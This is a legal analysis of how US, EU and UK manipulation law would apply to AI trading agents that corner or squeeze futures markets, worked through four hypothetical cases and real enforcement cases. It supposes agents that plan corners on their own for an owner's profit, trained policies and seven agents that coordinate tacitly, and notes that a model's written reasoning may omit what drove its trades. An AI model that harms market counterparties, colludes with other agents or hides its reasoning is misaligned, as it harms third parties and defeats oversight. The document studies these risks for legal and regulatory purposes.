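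Four imagined cases show where US law would work and where it would struggle.

| Case | What the owner asks for | What chooses the trades | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A corner in one contract | Any AI agent | The owner's instruction |
| B | The highest profit | A language model, which plans a corner | The model's written plan, which the owner hasn't read |
| C | The highest profit | A policy trained by reinforcement learning | Orders, and a file of numbers |
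| D | The highest profit, from each of seven owners | Seven agents that never exchange messages | Seven accounts, each within its position limit |

In cases A, B and C, the agent carries out the 30-million-contract corner from the worked example and makes about $40 million. In all three, the contract has no position limit and nobody lies.

In case D, the agents carry out the seven-trader squeeze, with each trader at the limit of 2.5 million contracts. The owners make about $40,000 each. If the shorts own none of the goods, they end up about $28 million worse off.

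### An owner who wants the corner

Case A is the easiest, because the software is only the owner's tool. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would violate the Commodity Exchange Act may be held responsible as if he had done it himself. The owner might be guilty of an attempt even if the agent refused, because instructing an agent with a funded account could be the act that an attempt requires.

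Few owners will put such an instruction in writing, so prosecutors may have to infer the purpose from how the software works. They did this in the case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader who commissioned two programs in 2011. The programs placed a small order that he wanted to fill and much larger orders on the other side of the market, which pushed the price towards the small one. Then they canceled the large orders. One round in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison for spoofing and fraud.

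The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs canceled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as part of one was filled, or once the small order was filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia had earlier explained, "That's just how it was programmed", but in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago decided that the cancellation rules clearly indicated an intent to cancel and that the trading record supported this.

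A program's design would usually be weaker evidence of a corner than of spoofing. A program that withdraws its order whenever somebody accepts part of it has few honest uses, but one that holds long contracts into delivery when supplies are low might belong to a cornerer or to a speculator who expects a shortage and hopes to profit from it. The design would be stronger evidence of a corner if the designer had rewarded the agent for the price that shorts paid, instead of for profit.

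The case against Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, relied more on what its managers knew. The SEC (2014) found that in the last two seconds of almost every trading day from June to December 2009, an Athena algorithm named Gravy bought or sold heavily to push closing prices in the firm's favor. Gravy accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Managers described this in emails as "owning the game". According to the business magazine CFO, when the trading failed to move a price, one manager wanted the algorithm to trade in larger size. Athena paid $1 million without admitting the findings.

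The owner in case B or C could end up in a similar position. If he learns halfway through the squeeze why his account is doing so well and leaves the agent running, the authorities could argue that the corner was his from then on. He would reply, with some support from the Volkart decision, that he had come to control the market by accident. That defense is much weaker for any units he accepted after he found out.

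### Is software an "agent, or other person"?

If the trader in case B were an employee, the owner's ignorance wouldn't matter much. Under the Commodity Exchange Act's clause on the liability of principals (FindLaw), the act of any "official, agent, or other person" counts as the act of the individual or company he works for, as long as he acts within the scope of his job. The clause dates to 1922 (U.S. Code, 1999), and a CFTC rule, *Liability of principal for act of agent* (Code of Federal Regulations), repeats it. A company whose trader corners a market therefore can't escape liability by showing that its directors asked only for profits.

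It is uncertain whether the clause covers software. The words "or other person" suggest that an agent is also a person, and the Act's definition of a person, in the U.S. Code's *Commodity Exchanges* (2015), lists individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. The clause also refers to "his employment or office", and software has neither. But the definition uses the word "includes", so it may cover more than the entities it lists. Congress presumably wanted firms to answer for whoever trades on their behalf, and it would be odd if a firm could avoid that responsibility by replacing its traders with a program.

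Whose intent counts may not matter for deciding who made the trades. The orders came from the owner's account, used his money and followed from his decision to switch the agent on. Robinhood's terms already treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's. Those terms don't bind the CFTC, but a court would probably agree that the owner made the trades.

The clause transfers an "act, omission, or failure". An employee's purpose comes along with the act, but a program may have no purpose to transfer. LexBlog's contributors note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but they think it is unclear how this applies to a system that acts on its own logic.

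The gap is wider in criminal law. Peterson and Nolette (2025) report in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* that federal enforcement officials are confident in their existing powers. Peterson and Nolette doubt that this confidence is justified for crimes that require a particular state of mind. A company can commit such a crime, they note, but its guilt depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees". In case B, no employee had wrongful intent.

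A court could get around this by treating the model's plan as a purpose in the legal sense. The law already treats companies as having purposes, but those purposes belong to people who work there and could have refused. Sending an owner to prison for a purpose that existed only in a program would punish him for something no person wanted. This objection is much weaker against a civil penalty, especially one that only takes back the profit.

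If courts did apply the clause to software, they would also have to ask whether cornering a market falls within the scope of the agent's job. Employers aren't liable for what an employee does while off on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction to harm by AI agents under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. It compares an agent that drifts from what its user wanted to an employee who takes a detour or goes on a frolic, and it uses the record of exchanges between user and agent as its main evidence. By that comparison, the owner in case B would probably lose, because the agent cornered the market with his money, for his benefit, and in pursuit of the only goal he had given it.

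### What the written plan proves

If the agent in case B wrote that it would accept 19.5 million units, keep them off the market and charge the remaining shorts $14.75, the statement would be evidence of what the agent was doing, and perhaps of what its owner could have known. A human trader who wrote the same thing would be close to confessing.

The plan is quite good evidence about the agent, as Ouyang and Sui's experiment suggests. It would help the CFTC show that the high price was the aim and not a side effect. It would also help show causation, because the agent had predicted the price that its own deliveries then produced.

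Still, an agent's account of its reasons can be incomplete. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. So a log that never mentions a squeeze wouldn't clear the agent. Training a model to produce innocent-looking logs may change the logs without changing the trades.

The plan is evidence of what the owner wanted only if he saw it, so it proves nothing if he had switched approvals off and never looked. If his settings required approval and he read the plan before agreeing to it, he chose a method that works by forcing up the price, and a court could hardly treat that as mere knowledge rather than intent.

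Some owners will see an alarming summary, guess what it means and deliberately stop reading. Criminal courts call this willful blindness and treat it as a kind of knowledge. But manipulation requires purpose, not just knowledge, so willful blindness probably isn't enough to prove it.

This discourages owners from reading their agents' plans, since doing so makes them easier to convict. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial institutions to document what users intended and to audit how their algorithms trade. A saved instruction not to squeeze anyone would help the owner in case B, although a judge might give little weight to one sentence of boilerplate above a demand for the highest possible profit. Audits also carry a risk, because a firm that keeps running its agent after learning from an audit that the agent squeezes shorts is in the same position as Athena was.

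### Recklessness and the published warnings

In case C there is no plan to read, but investigators can still test the policy. They could run it in a simulated market, vary how much of the good the shorts can find elsewhere, and see whether it takes large deliveries only when this traps them. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, argues that simulations can include the mechanics of real trading and other traders' responses to a manipulator, which theoretical models mostly leave out. Such a test might establish that the policy squeezes shorts whenever it can, but a court could not learn from it what the owner wanted, other than to make money.

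Recklessness is enough only under Rule 180.1, which covers deception. Nobody lied in case C, and the agent took delivery of everything it needed for the squeeze, so even Judge Blakey's theory that a large position can itself deceive would fit poorly. Proving recklessness would therefore probably not help the CFTC.

It would help the CFTC if the agent also misled somebody. If the language model in case B told a broker that it was buying for industrial customers, as Hamanaka did with copper, the CFTC would have to show that the owner ignored the risk of such a lie, and that he knew of this risk or it was too obvious to miss.

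By 2026, owners had plenty of warning that trading agents could manipulate markets or behave unexpectedly. Byrd's agent learned to shift the tone of its social media posts for profit, and Shearer and Rauterberg's agent learned to move a benchmark. In the spring of 2026, Ropes & Gray published an article for financial firms describing studies in which agents found manipulative strategies without human direction. Robinhood warns its customers that agents can behave in unexpected ways.

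A warning that general is unlikely to make a retail customer reckless, because ordinary care for retail customers doesn't include reading simulation papers. A trading firm is different because testing software before it goes live is part of its business. If the firm's own simulations showed the agent misleading other traders and the firm released it unchanged, the firm knew about the danger. A firm that had heard of the research but tested nothing would be a closer case, and its excuse would weaken with each new study or official alert.

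No published experiment has yet shown an agent learning to corner a market with delivery, so an owner could fairly say that the danger of a corner in particular was speculative.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) consider recklessness in deploying a system as a possible response to what they call the responsibility gap. A court would then ask what risk the owner accepted when he switched the agent on, rather than what he wanted when it traded. This approach suits case C well. But a court couldn't use it against a corner that involved no deception unless Congress changed the Commodity Exchange Act, which doesn't prohibit reckless corners.

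### Who has to supervise

Some duties don't depend on intent. For example, the CFTC's Rule 166.3 requires firms registered with it, such as futures brokers, to supervise diligently how their employees and agents handle accounts. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that existing rules apply when they use AI, but their letter didn't explain how the intent requirement works for an autonomous system.

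The owner in case B or C has no such duty if he is a private person trading his own money, and many firms that trade only for themselves don't have to register either. His broker does, but mainly for its own staff and agents. An outside agent that the customer connected works for the customer, so Robinhood can say that it doesn't supervise such agents. A broker would find this harder to argue about an agent built into its own app.

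The Act also lets the CFTC pursue people who control a violator, such as the head of a trading firm. The CFTC must prove that the controlling person didn't act in good faith or knowingly induced the violation. An owner who gave a powerful agent a large account and no limits might well fail the good-faith test. But the controlled violator has to be a "person", and it's unclear whether software counts as one. The CFTC could instead treat the owner as the controller of his company, but then the company must have violated the Act, and it can't have manipulated the price if nobody in it intended to.

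### The programmer

Prosecutors have tried to convict a developer, Jitesh Thakkar, for a customer's trades. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities linked to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. One function kept Sarao's large orders behind everyone else's at the same price, and canceled them as soon as anyone traded with part of one. Thakkar earned about $24,000 for the work. Sarao made more than $13 million in illegal profits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*.

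In *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, the Justice Department charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Perkins Coie (2019) explained that to win on the spoofing counts, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar knew or had reason to know what Sarao was doing and gave Sarao substantial help. Thakkar said the program he supplied to Sarao had legitimate uses. His lawyer compared him to a phone salesman whose customer later uses the phone in a drug deal.

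The judge threw out the conspiracy charge mid-trial because he saw no evidence of an agreement between the two men. He had also refused to let the jury convict based on willful blindness, and he called what remained a "thin case". Ten of the 12 jurors favored acquittal, and according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the government decided not to retry the defendant.

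The CFTC did better against the company, Edge, which accepted a court order to pay $72,600 for aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). The order states that Edge knew how he planned to use the function. The CFTC agreed to permanently drop its claims against Thakkar himself (Rosen, 2020). The lawyer Stacie Hartman writes that before this case, the industry hadn't understood that liability for spoofing could extend beyond traders and their firms.

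Thakkar wrote an unusual function for one customer he had met, and prosecutors still couldn't persuade a jury to convict him. The developer of a general language model has millions of customers and knows nothing about the account in case B. The Act covers people who "willfully" aid a violation, and knowing that a model might misbehave falls well short of that. A vendor would be much more exposed to liability if it sold an agent tuned to look for trapped shorts.

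### Seven owners and no agreement

Case D is harder than the others because nobody in it can corner the market alone. Each owner holds 2.5 million contracts, and the shorts can find 10 million units at the normal price. If the CFTC applied its four-part test to one owner at a time, it would fail to show that he had the ability to influence the price before it reached the question of his intent.

To add the seven positions together, the authorities need a link between the owners. Criminal conspiracy requires an agreement, and the Thakkar case shows that a judge may stop a trial when the government can't prove one. The antitrust laws, which Minpeco used against the Hunts, also require an agreement, so competitors who merely watch and copy each other's prices aren't breaking them. The Commodity Exchange Act covers anyone who "acts in combination or concert with any other person" in a violation,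 but it is hard to say that seven people who have never heard of each other are acting in concert.

Position limits work similarly. The CFTC counts several traders' positions as one if the traders follow an express or implied agreement. In the 1970s, it sued seven members of the Hunt family who had together held many times the limit in soybean futures. A federal appeals court agreed in 1979 that they had traded as a group, and the CFTC didn't need a signed contract to prove it. But a court can examine a family's shared offices, loans and conversations. The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations learned to hold back together by reacting to the price, and left no such evidence.

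A log of messages between the agents could show seven programs agreeing on how many units each takes. That evidence might not settle whether their owners have agreed, which depends on the same unanswered question as in case B, whether the law treats a program as its owner's agent.

The authorities might do better to look for a common supplier. If a vendor told seven customers that its agent makes the most money when others run it too, and they signed up on that understanding, a court could find an agreement even though the customers never spoke to each other. That reasoning wouldn't apply if the vendor sold everyone the same model without making that claim.

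### Keeping the intent standard or replacing it

US regulators haven't said whose intent they think should count. At a public forum on 28 October 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable for what trading software does, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

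Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs only adjustment to deal with AI. He points out that courts have learned to handle medical cases in which patients struggle to show what caused their injuries, and says they can do the same with AI. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument is persuasive for a person injured by a faulty machine, but it offers little to the shorts, who have lost only money. Negligence law in the United States usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If the shorts sue for manipulation instead, they have to prove specific intent.

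Others think the intent standard fails when nobody can see why a system acted. Yavar Bathaee made this argument about "black box" AI in 2018. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, applies it to trading agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which could manipulate a market whether or not any human specifically intended it. Joe Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, writes in the firm's article series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor "whose intent is to mislead the market", and that agentic AI directly threatens this assumption.

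They are right that cases B and C are a problem, but opacity isn't the main reason. Judges can't see inside human heads either, and they routinely infer purpose from conduct. In case B, the CFTC can read the reasoning in plain English, but it still struggles because it can't attribute the purpose to anyone the law can punish. Better tools for explaining what a model does would therefore help investigators less than one might expect. Case A, in which the owner wants the corner, needs no new law even if the software is opaque.

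Reformers have proposed several replacements. Strict liability would make an owner answer for whatever his agent did, while negligence would make him liable only if he had failed to take reasonable care. Bathaee rejected strict liability and suggested that courts relax the intent requirement on a sliding scale as a system becomes more autonomous and harder to understand. Azzutti, writing mainly about EU law, would define manipulation by the harm it does and adjust liability in layers.

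A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 combined two of these ideas. It would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for the model's breaches of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It didn't pass, and it wouldn't have covered corners in commodity futures. *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes a proposal by the law professor Tom Lin to keep the offenses as they are and change the penalties, raising them for firms whose AI misbehaves and lowering them for firms that had tried to prevent it. That would encourage testing, but the penalties would apply only if a court had first found an offense.

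Hall wants Congress to act promptly rather than leave the rules to emerge case by case through enforcement. In a later article for Davis Polk, he suggests asking which system produced an outcome and who put that system into the market. In cases B and C, the owner clearly did, perhaps along with the vendor. But answering these questions doesn't establish whether the outcome was wrongful.

Yesha Yadav, a law professor, argued in 2016 that negligence and strict liability also fit algorithmic markets badly. Even careful programmers can't foresee everything an algorithm will do, so a negligence standard would miss a lot of harm, and strict liability would punish people who could not have done better. Her argument is fair for accidents in general, but a corner is easier to prevent because it requires an enormous position, and an owner can set a limit on the agent's position in advance.

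### The honest buyer

The most serious objection to dropping intent is that the law would also catch large honest traders. Coscia raised a version of this objection, noting that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The Seventh Circuit answered that the intent requirement separates spoofing from ordinary orders that a trader cancels when conditions change. Without that requirement, the spoofing law would threaten nearly everyone who trades fast.

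Suppose a food company needs 19.5 million units for its factories, buys futures for that amount at $10 and takes delivery on all of them. Finding the last unit costs the shorts $14.75, just as in cases A, B and C. A test based only on price would condemn the company along with the cornerer. Such companies and speculators would then buy fewer futures, and farmers and merchants who hedge by selling futures would get a worse price.

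The company then puts the goods into its products, while the agent resells its units for $9.50, having just sold contracts for the same good at $14.75. A rule could therefore depend on whether a trader took delivery of far more than he could use, sold his remaining contracts at the raised price and then disposed of the goods at a loss. It would apply to cases B and C without any inquiry into the intent of the owner or the model. It would also wrongly cover some traders, such as a merchant whose biggest customer cancels an order in the delivery month.

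Such mistakes would be tolerable if the only consequence were giving up the profit from the squeeze, and prison and heavy fines were still reserved for people who meant to cause it. The merchant would lose a windfall, and the owner in case B would lose $40 million that he hadn't known he was about to make. But losing the profit would be a weak deterrent, because if the authorities caught only half of such corners, an owner could still expect to keep $20 million on average. Adding a penalty for owners who took no reasonable precautions, along the lines of the 2023 bill, would give them a reason to set position limits and to read what their agents write.

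The same rule would do little in case D. Each of the seven owners took delivery of about 1.9 million units, sold his other contracts at the raised price and resold the goods at a loss, so the rule would cover his conduct. But the authorities could recover at most $40,000 from each owner, while the shorts lost about $28 million. If the law made the owners pay for the harm instead, each would owe about $4 million for a position within the exchange's limit, because of what six strangers' software did in the same week. Few traders would hold a full position near delivery on those terms, whether or not they used an agent.

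## Law that looks at effects: the EU and the UK

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), defines manipulation mainly by what the trading does to the market, so European regulators don't need to prove that a trader meant to move the price. It has applied since July 2016, and the UK kept it with small changes after leaving the EU. The owner in case B, who asked only for the highest profit, would therefore face much greater legal risk in Paris or London than in Chicago.

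### A definition without a purpose

Article 12(1)(a) covers any transaction, order "or any other behaviour" that gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". It also covers conduct that is only likely to have one of these effects. A failed squeeze can therefore be manipulation even if nobody planned it, whereas in the US attempted manipulation requires specific intent.

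Unlike the clause on trades, other parts of Article 12 depend on what a person knew. Spreading a false rumour, for example, is manipulation only if the person knew or should have known that it was false. The preamble to the EU's companion law on criminal penalties, *Directive 2014/57/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), confirms that sanctions under the regulation "do not require that intent is proven".

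Article 12(2) then lists conduct that counts as manipulation, and the first item is close to a corner. It covers conduct "to secure a dominant position" in a financial instrument or a related commodity contract, whether the trader dominates supply or demand, and whether he acts alone or "in collaboration" with others. The conduct must fix prices or create other unfair trading conditions, or be likely to.

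Article 12(2)(a) would avoid one of the arguments Judge Miller accepted in the BP case, that a corner requires control of the physical supply. Dominance over demand is enough under the article, and a trader who can demand 30 million units when the shorts can easily find only 10 million seems to have that dominance.

A defence lawyer might argue that conduct "to secure" a dominant position must be intended to secure one. Even then, the regulator would have to prove intent about the size of the position, which is easier to prove than intent about the price. In case C, where no person intended to secure a dominant position or affect the price, the regulator could fall back on Article 12(1)(a).

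Under that clause, the regulator would still have to establish that $14.75 was an abnormal or artificial price, much as the CFTC would. An annex to the regulation lists warning signs, but they don't prove manipulation by themselves. The price comparisons and shipping records that Pirrong used to study Ferruzzi's soybeans would be just as useful in Europe. Unlike the CFTC, a European regulator would not also have to prove intent.

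### Legitimate reasons

A trader has a defence under Article 12(1)(a) if he shows that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Only a national regulator can accept a practice. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the regulator has to consider, among other things, how transparent the practice is, whether it helps liquidity and whether other traders have time to react to it. Acceptance in one market doesn't apply in others.

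This makes the defence very narrow. The food company that needed 19.5 million units for its factories had a good reason to buy them, but it would also need a regulator to have accepted buying of that kind. If none has, the company must argue that a price isn't artificial when the buyer really wants the goods, so its purpose still matters as evidence about the price. The defence also applies only to Article 12(1)(a), so it wouldn't help the company against a charge of dominating demand.

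In practice, honest large buyers depend on regulators not to pursue them. This is a drawback of judging trades by their effects, and the Seventh Circuit had a similar danger in mind when it defended the intent requirement for spoofing. The possible penalties make this worse, because national regulators must have the power to take back the profit and impose a fine of at least three times that amount.

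### Who answers for the software

In the US, the owner's liability in case B may depend on whether software counts as an "agent, or other person" whose purpose the law can attribute to him. That question matters much less in Europe, because the owner is a party to the trades and the regulator doesn't need to attribute a purpose to him. The Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) takes a similar view. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) places responsibility on the people or companies that design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. Read literally, this would include the model's developer, but it is the AFM's suggested approach and not yet law.

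If the owner is a company, Article 12(4) extends the rules, subject to national law, to the people who "participate in the decision" to carry out the trading. This is usually easy to apply to human traders. In case B, somebody at the company decided to launch the agent, and perhaps somebody else approved its budget, but nobody decided to squeeze the shorts. A court could treat launching the agent or approving its budget as participation, or it could conclude that no person took the relevant decision. The company itself would probably be liable either way.

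National law may still require some fault, such as carelessness, before a regulator can impose a fine. An owner who had tested his agent and capped its position might therefore have a better defence in some countries than in others.

### Where intent returns

Prosecutors usually have to prove more than regulators do. Under the 2014 directive, EU countries must treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional, with a maximum prison sentence of four years or more. A large profit or price change can make a case serious, so a $40 million corner would qualify. The directive leaves out the clause on dominant positions but covers a trader who deliberately secures an artificial price, so the owner in case A could go to prison.

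The owners in cases B and C would be safe from prosecution unless their country had gone further than the directive requires. Its preamble allows countries to punish reckless or seriously negligent manipulation too. The directive also makes companies liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed "a person under its authority" to commit the offence for the company's benefit. That covers a rogue trader but may not cover a rogue agent because, as in the US, software may not be a "person".

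The UK never took part in the directive. Under section 90 of its *Financial Services Act 2012*, a person faces up to ten years in prison for intentionally creating a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value. Prosecutors must also prove either that the person intended the impression to make someone trade, or that they knew it was misleading or were reckless about whether it was, and were at least aware that someone would probably gain or lose by it.

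Even case A would be difficult to prosecute under this section. The owner took real deliveries and told no lies, and the shorts did have to pay $14.75. A prosecutor could argue that the price made the goods look scarcer than they were, but she would have to prove that the owner intended to create that impression, not only to make money. In the UK, it may be much easier to fine someone for a corner than to prosecute them.

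Prosecutors also lost the best-known European squeeze case to reach a verdict. In October 2008, the carmaker Porsche revealed that it held 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, so less than 6% was left for short sellers, who owed more shares than that. The share price briefly passed €1,000. Prosecutors in Stuttgart charged Porsche's former chief executive and finance director with manipulation, alleging that the company had misled investors about its plans to take control of Volkswagen. A court acquitted both men in March 2016. The charges concerned Porsche's statements to the market, not its dominance, and the Market Abuse Regulation didn't yet apply, so the verdict is little guide to how a court would read Article 12(2)(a).

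### Coscia in London

Michael Coscia, whom a US court sent to prison for spoofing, also ran a decoy program on ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange, from 6 September to 18 October 2011. The *Final Notice* (2013), the UK Financial Conduct Authority's penalty decision, describes the same pattern of small and large orders he used in Chicago, with a time limit of about 0.3 seconds on each round. In Brent crude oil futures, 44.5% of the small orders were filled completely, compared with 0.1% of the large ones.

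Coscia made $279,920 in London and had to pay $903,176. The payment was his profit with interest, plus a fine of three times the profit, less 30% of the fine because he settled early.

Under UK guidance at the time, a person could commit market abuse without intending to. The FCA still found that Coscia had acted deliberately, and gave this as one reason for placing his case at the second-highest of its five levels of seriousness. Intent therefore affected the size of his UK penalty, whereas in the US, where the CFTC fined him at the same time, it decided whether he had committed an offence at all. The law firm Stinson Leonard Street's *High Frequency Trader “Spoofs” And “Layers” His Way To Penalties* observed that "intent is the key to a spoof".

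The comparison doesn't show that the UK approach would work against an owner who didn't intend to manipulate the market. Coscia settled, and the program's design made his purpose obvious, so nobody had to decide whether the FCA could have fined him without that intent.

UK law then also protected careful traders. The FCA could not fine someone if it had good reason to believe that they had taken "all reasonable precautions" to avoid market abuse. An owner in case B who had tested the agent and limited its position could have relied on this. Article 12 contains no such exemption. Restoring one would be a sensible way to protect careful owners without again requiring proof of intent.

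### Duties on firms that trade by algorithm

A European trading firm can break the law even if its software has not manipulated a market. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and to have controls that prevent disorderly trading. These controls must also ensure that nobody can use a firm's systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation.

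A technical standard known as RTS 6 contains the details. Firms must have compliance staff who understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work. They must also test and monitor their algorithms, assess their systems every year, and keep records from which investigators can reconstruct trading decisions. They need a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

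Some of these duties would do little against a corner. Canceling every open order would stop the agent from buying more, but the firm would still hold 30 million contracts. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. But a corner doesn't need unusually many messages. A test in a simulated market that doesn't model delivery would miss the squeeze.

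The standard also has a more useful requirement, which the AFM points out: algorithms must not behave in an unintended manner. If the firm in case C insists that it never meant its agent to corner the market, it has a good defence to a US manipulation charge but comes close to admitting a breach of the European standard. A regulator could then fine it for poor testing or controls without having to prove that the price was artificial.

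MiFID II and RTS 6 don't explicitly mention AI, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, issued a non-binding briefing on how the existing rules apply (ESMA, 2026). According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, regulators should check whether firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains solely responsible for complying with the rules.

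ESMA also expects firms to retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour. An agent that keeps learning while it trades may behave differently every day, so its owner would have to freeze it between tests or test it almost constantly. The AFM wants firms to record each retraining and each change to an agent's objective. In case C, such records could show whether the designer had ever rewarded the agent for the price that shorts paid.

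These duties cover investment firms and, according to a copy of ESMA's briefing posted on regalert.today, trading-venue members that don't need authorisation as investment firms. They don't apply to most of the customers who began using agents in 2026, because a private person with an agent and a brokerage account is usually neither.

The UK has similar rules, some of them in the PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading*, written for banks and other firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises. The FCA reviewed several firms' controls on algorithmic trading in August 2025, and Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* suggests that UK firms also consider ESMA's briefing. On AI in general, the FCA's position in 2025 was to rely on its existing rules and not write new ones.

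### The four cases compared

The table shows the likely outcome for the owner in each case. The column on fines assumes that national law doesn't require more fault than the regulation does.

| Case | US manipulation law | EU or UK fine | EU or UK prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the owner asks for a corner | Liable | Liable | Likely to succeed in the EU, difficult in the UK |
| B: a language model plans one | Unclear, because only the model had the purpose | Probably liable | Unlikely to succeed unless the country punishes recklessness or negligence |
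| C: a trained policy carries one out | Probably not liable, because no person had the purpose | Probably liable | Unlikely to succeed unless the country punishes recklessness or negligence |
| D: seven agents squeeze together | Probably not liable, because each is too small and nobody agreed | Doubtful | Very unlikely to succeed |

European law makes the most difference in cases B and C, where the harm is clear but the purpose isn't, and less in case D.

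### Seven owners and one price

Article 12(2)(a) covers a group only if its members act "in collaboration". The seven owners don't know each other and their agents never exchange messages, so a regulator would struggle to prove collaboration.

Article 12(1)(a) doesn't require collaboration, and a regulator could apply it to each owner's trades separately. But the effect of those trades depends on the comparison used to measure it. Together, the agents took delivery of 13.25 million units and raised the price to $11.63. If one of them had taken none while the others kept to the plan, the price would have reached only $10.68, so each owner seems to be responsible for about 95 cents. Seven such contributions would total more than $6.60, about four times the actual rise. If only one agent had taken delivery, its 1.9 million units would not have moved the price, because the shorts could easily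 have found them. A regulator could use the first comparison to hold every owner liable, but each would then be liable for an effect that he could neither have caused alone nor easily have foreseen.

The AFM accepts that self-learning algorithms can coordinate without communication or bad intent. It is mainly concerned about wider gaps between buying and selling prices and higher trading costs, and doesn't discuss corners. It also asks whether authorities need more ways to act when interactions between models disrupt a market, which suggests existing powers may not be enough.

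The AFM reported in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not yet widespread, and it wants supervisors to settle who is accountable before that changes. It suggests that every agent able to place orders should have a person or company on record as its sponsor, and that any agent created by another agent should inherit its creator's legal status. This would help investigators trace the agent in case B to its owner, particularly if it had worked through other agents. In case D, investigators could identify all seven owners but would still have no collaboration to prove.

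Azzutti also treats tacit collusion as a separate problem from manipulation by a single agent. He finds EU law on algorithmic manipulation too uncertain, and liability and enforcement too fragmented. An owner in case B could face prosecution in one member state and only a fine in another. Besides a definition of manipulation based on harm, Azzutti proposes stricter duties for riskier AI systems, modeled on the EU's AI Act, and shared technology that lets regulators follow trading across markets and borders.

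The new definition would help in cases B and C, but in case D a court would still have to divide the harm among seven people. Shared surveillance looks more promising there. A regulator who noticed seven similar positions growing before delivery could order all the owners to reduce them without deciding who was to blame.

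## What exchanges and regulators can see and stop

An exchange can stop a corner without proving that anyone meant to move the price, as long as it notices in time. A growing position is subject first to a size limit, then to daily reports to the regulator, and then to exchange staff, who can order the trader to cut it. If these fail, the exchange can raise margins, restrict trading or cancel trades.

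### The limit on size

The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* caps speculative positions in 25 physical commodities, including wheat, coffee, silver and crude oil. In the last days before delivery, the cap is at or below 25% of the estimated deliverable supply, according to the compliance-software company FundApps. For crude oil, it falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the final three days (FindLaw's *Speculative Position Limit Levels*). Before the delivery period, federal caps mostly cover farm goods, so traders in many other markets may build much larger positions if they reduce them before the delivery-period caps apply.

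In the worked example, a cap of 25% would be 2.5 million contracts. The agents in cases A, B and C hold 30 million, 12 times as many. The federal rules in eCFR's *Limits on Positions* apply to any person who may "hold or control" a position, whatever his reasons. The owner in case B or C can't defend himself by saying the software chose the trades, because the contracts are in his account. The exchange can compare the account with the cap on the same day.

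The cap is only as good as the estimate of deliverable supply. Exchanges provide these estimates when the CFTC asks for them, and a strike or a bad harvest can make one obsolete. If only 5 million units were available in the worked example, instead of 10 million, it would take five traders at the cap to squeeze the shorts profitably, rather than seven. Even a badly outdated cap should stop a lone trader from cornering the market, because one trader at the cap would lose money unless supply fell to about 340,000 units, or 3% of the estimate.

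Many contracts have no federal cap. The caps cover 25 commodities, which do not include propane or crypto tokens. Exchanges set their own limits for some of the uncapped contracts, and for others they set only a level above which they may ask questions.

The federal rules also count contracts settled by delivery separately from contracts settled in cash. A trader could therefore hold the maximum in each and use one to move the price that determines the payout on the other. For natural gas, the CFTC allows much larger cash-settled positions, up to 10,000 contracts on each exchange, if the trader holds no contracts for physical delivery in the delivery month. That condition removes one way of moving the price, but the trader can still buy the gas itself.

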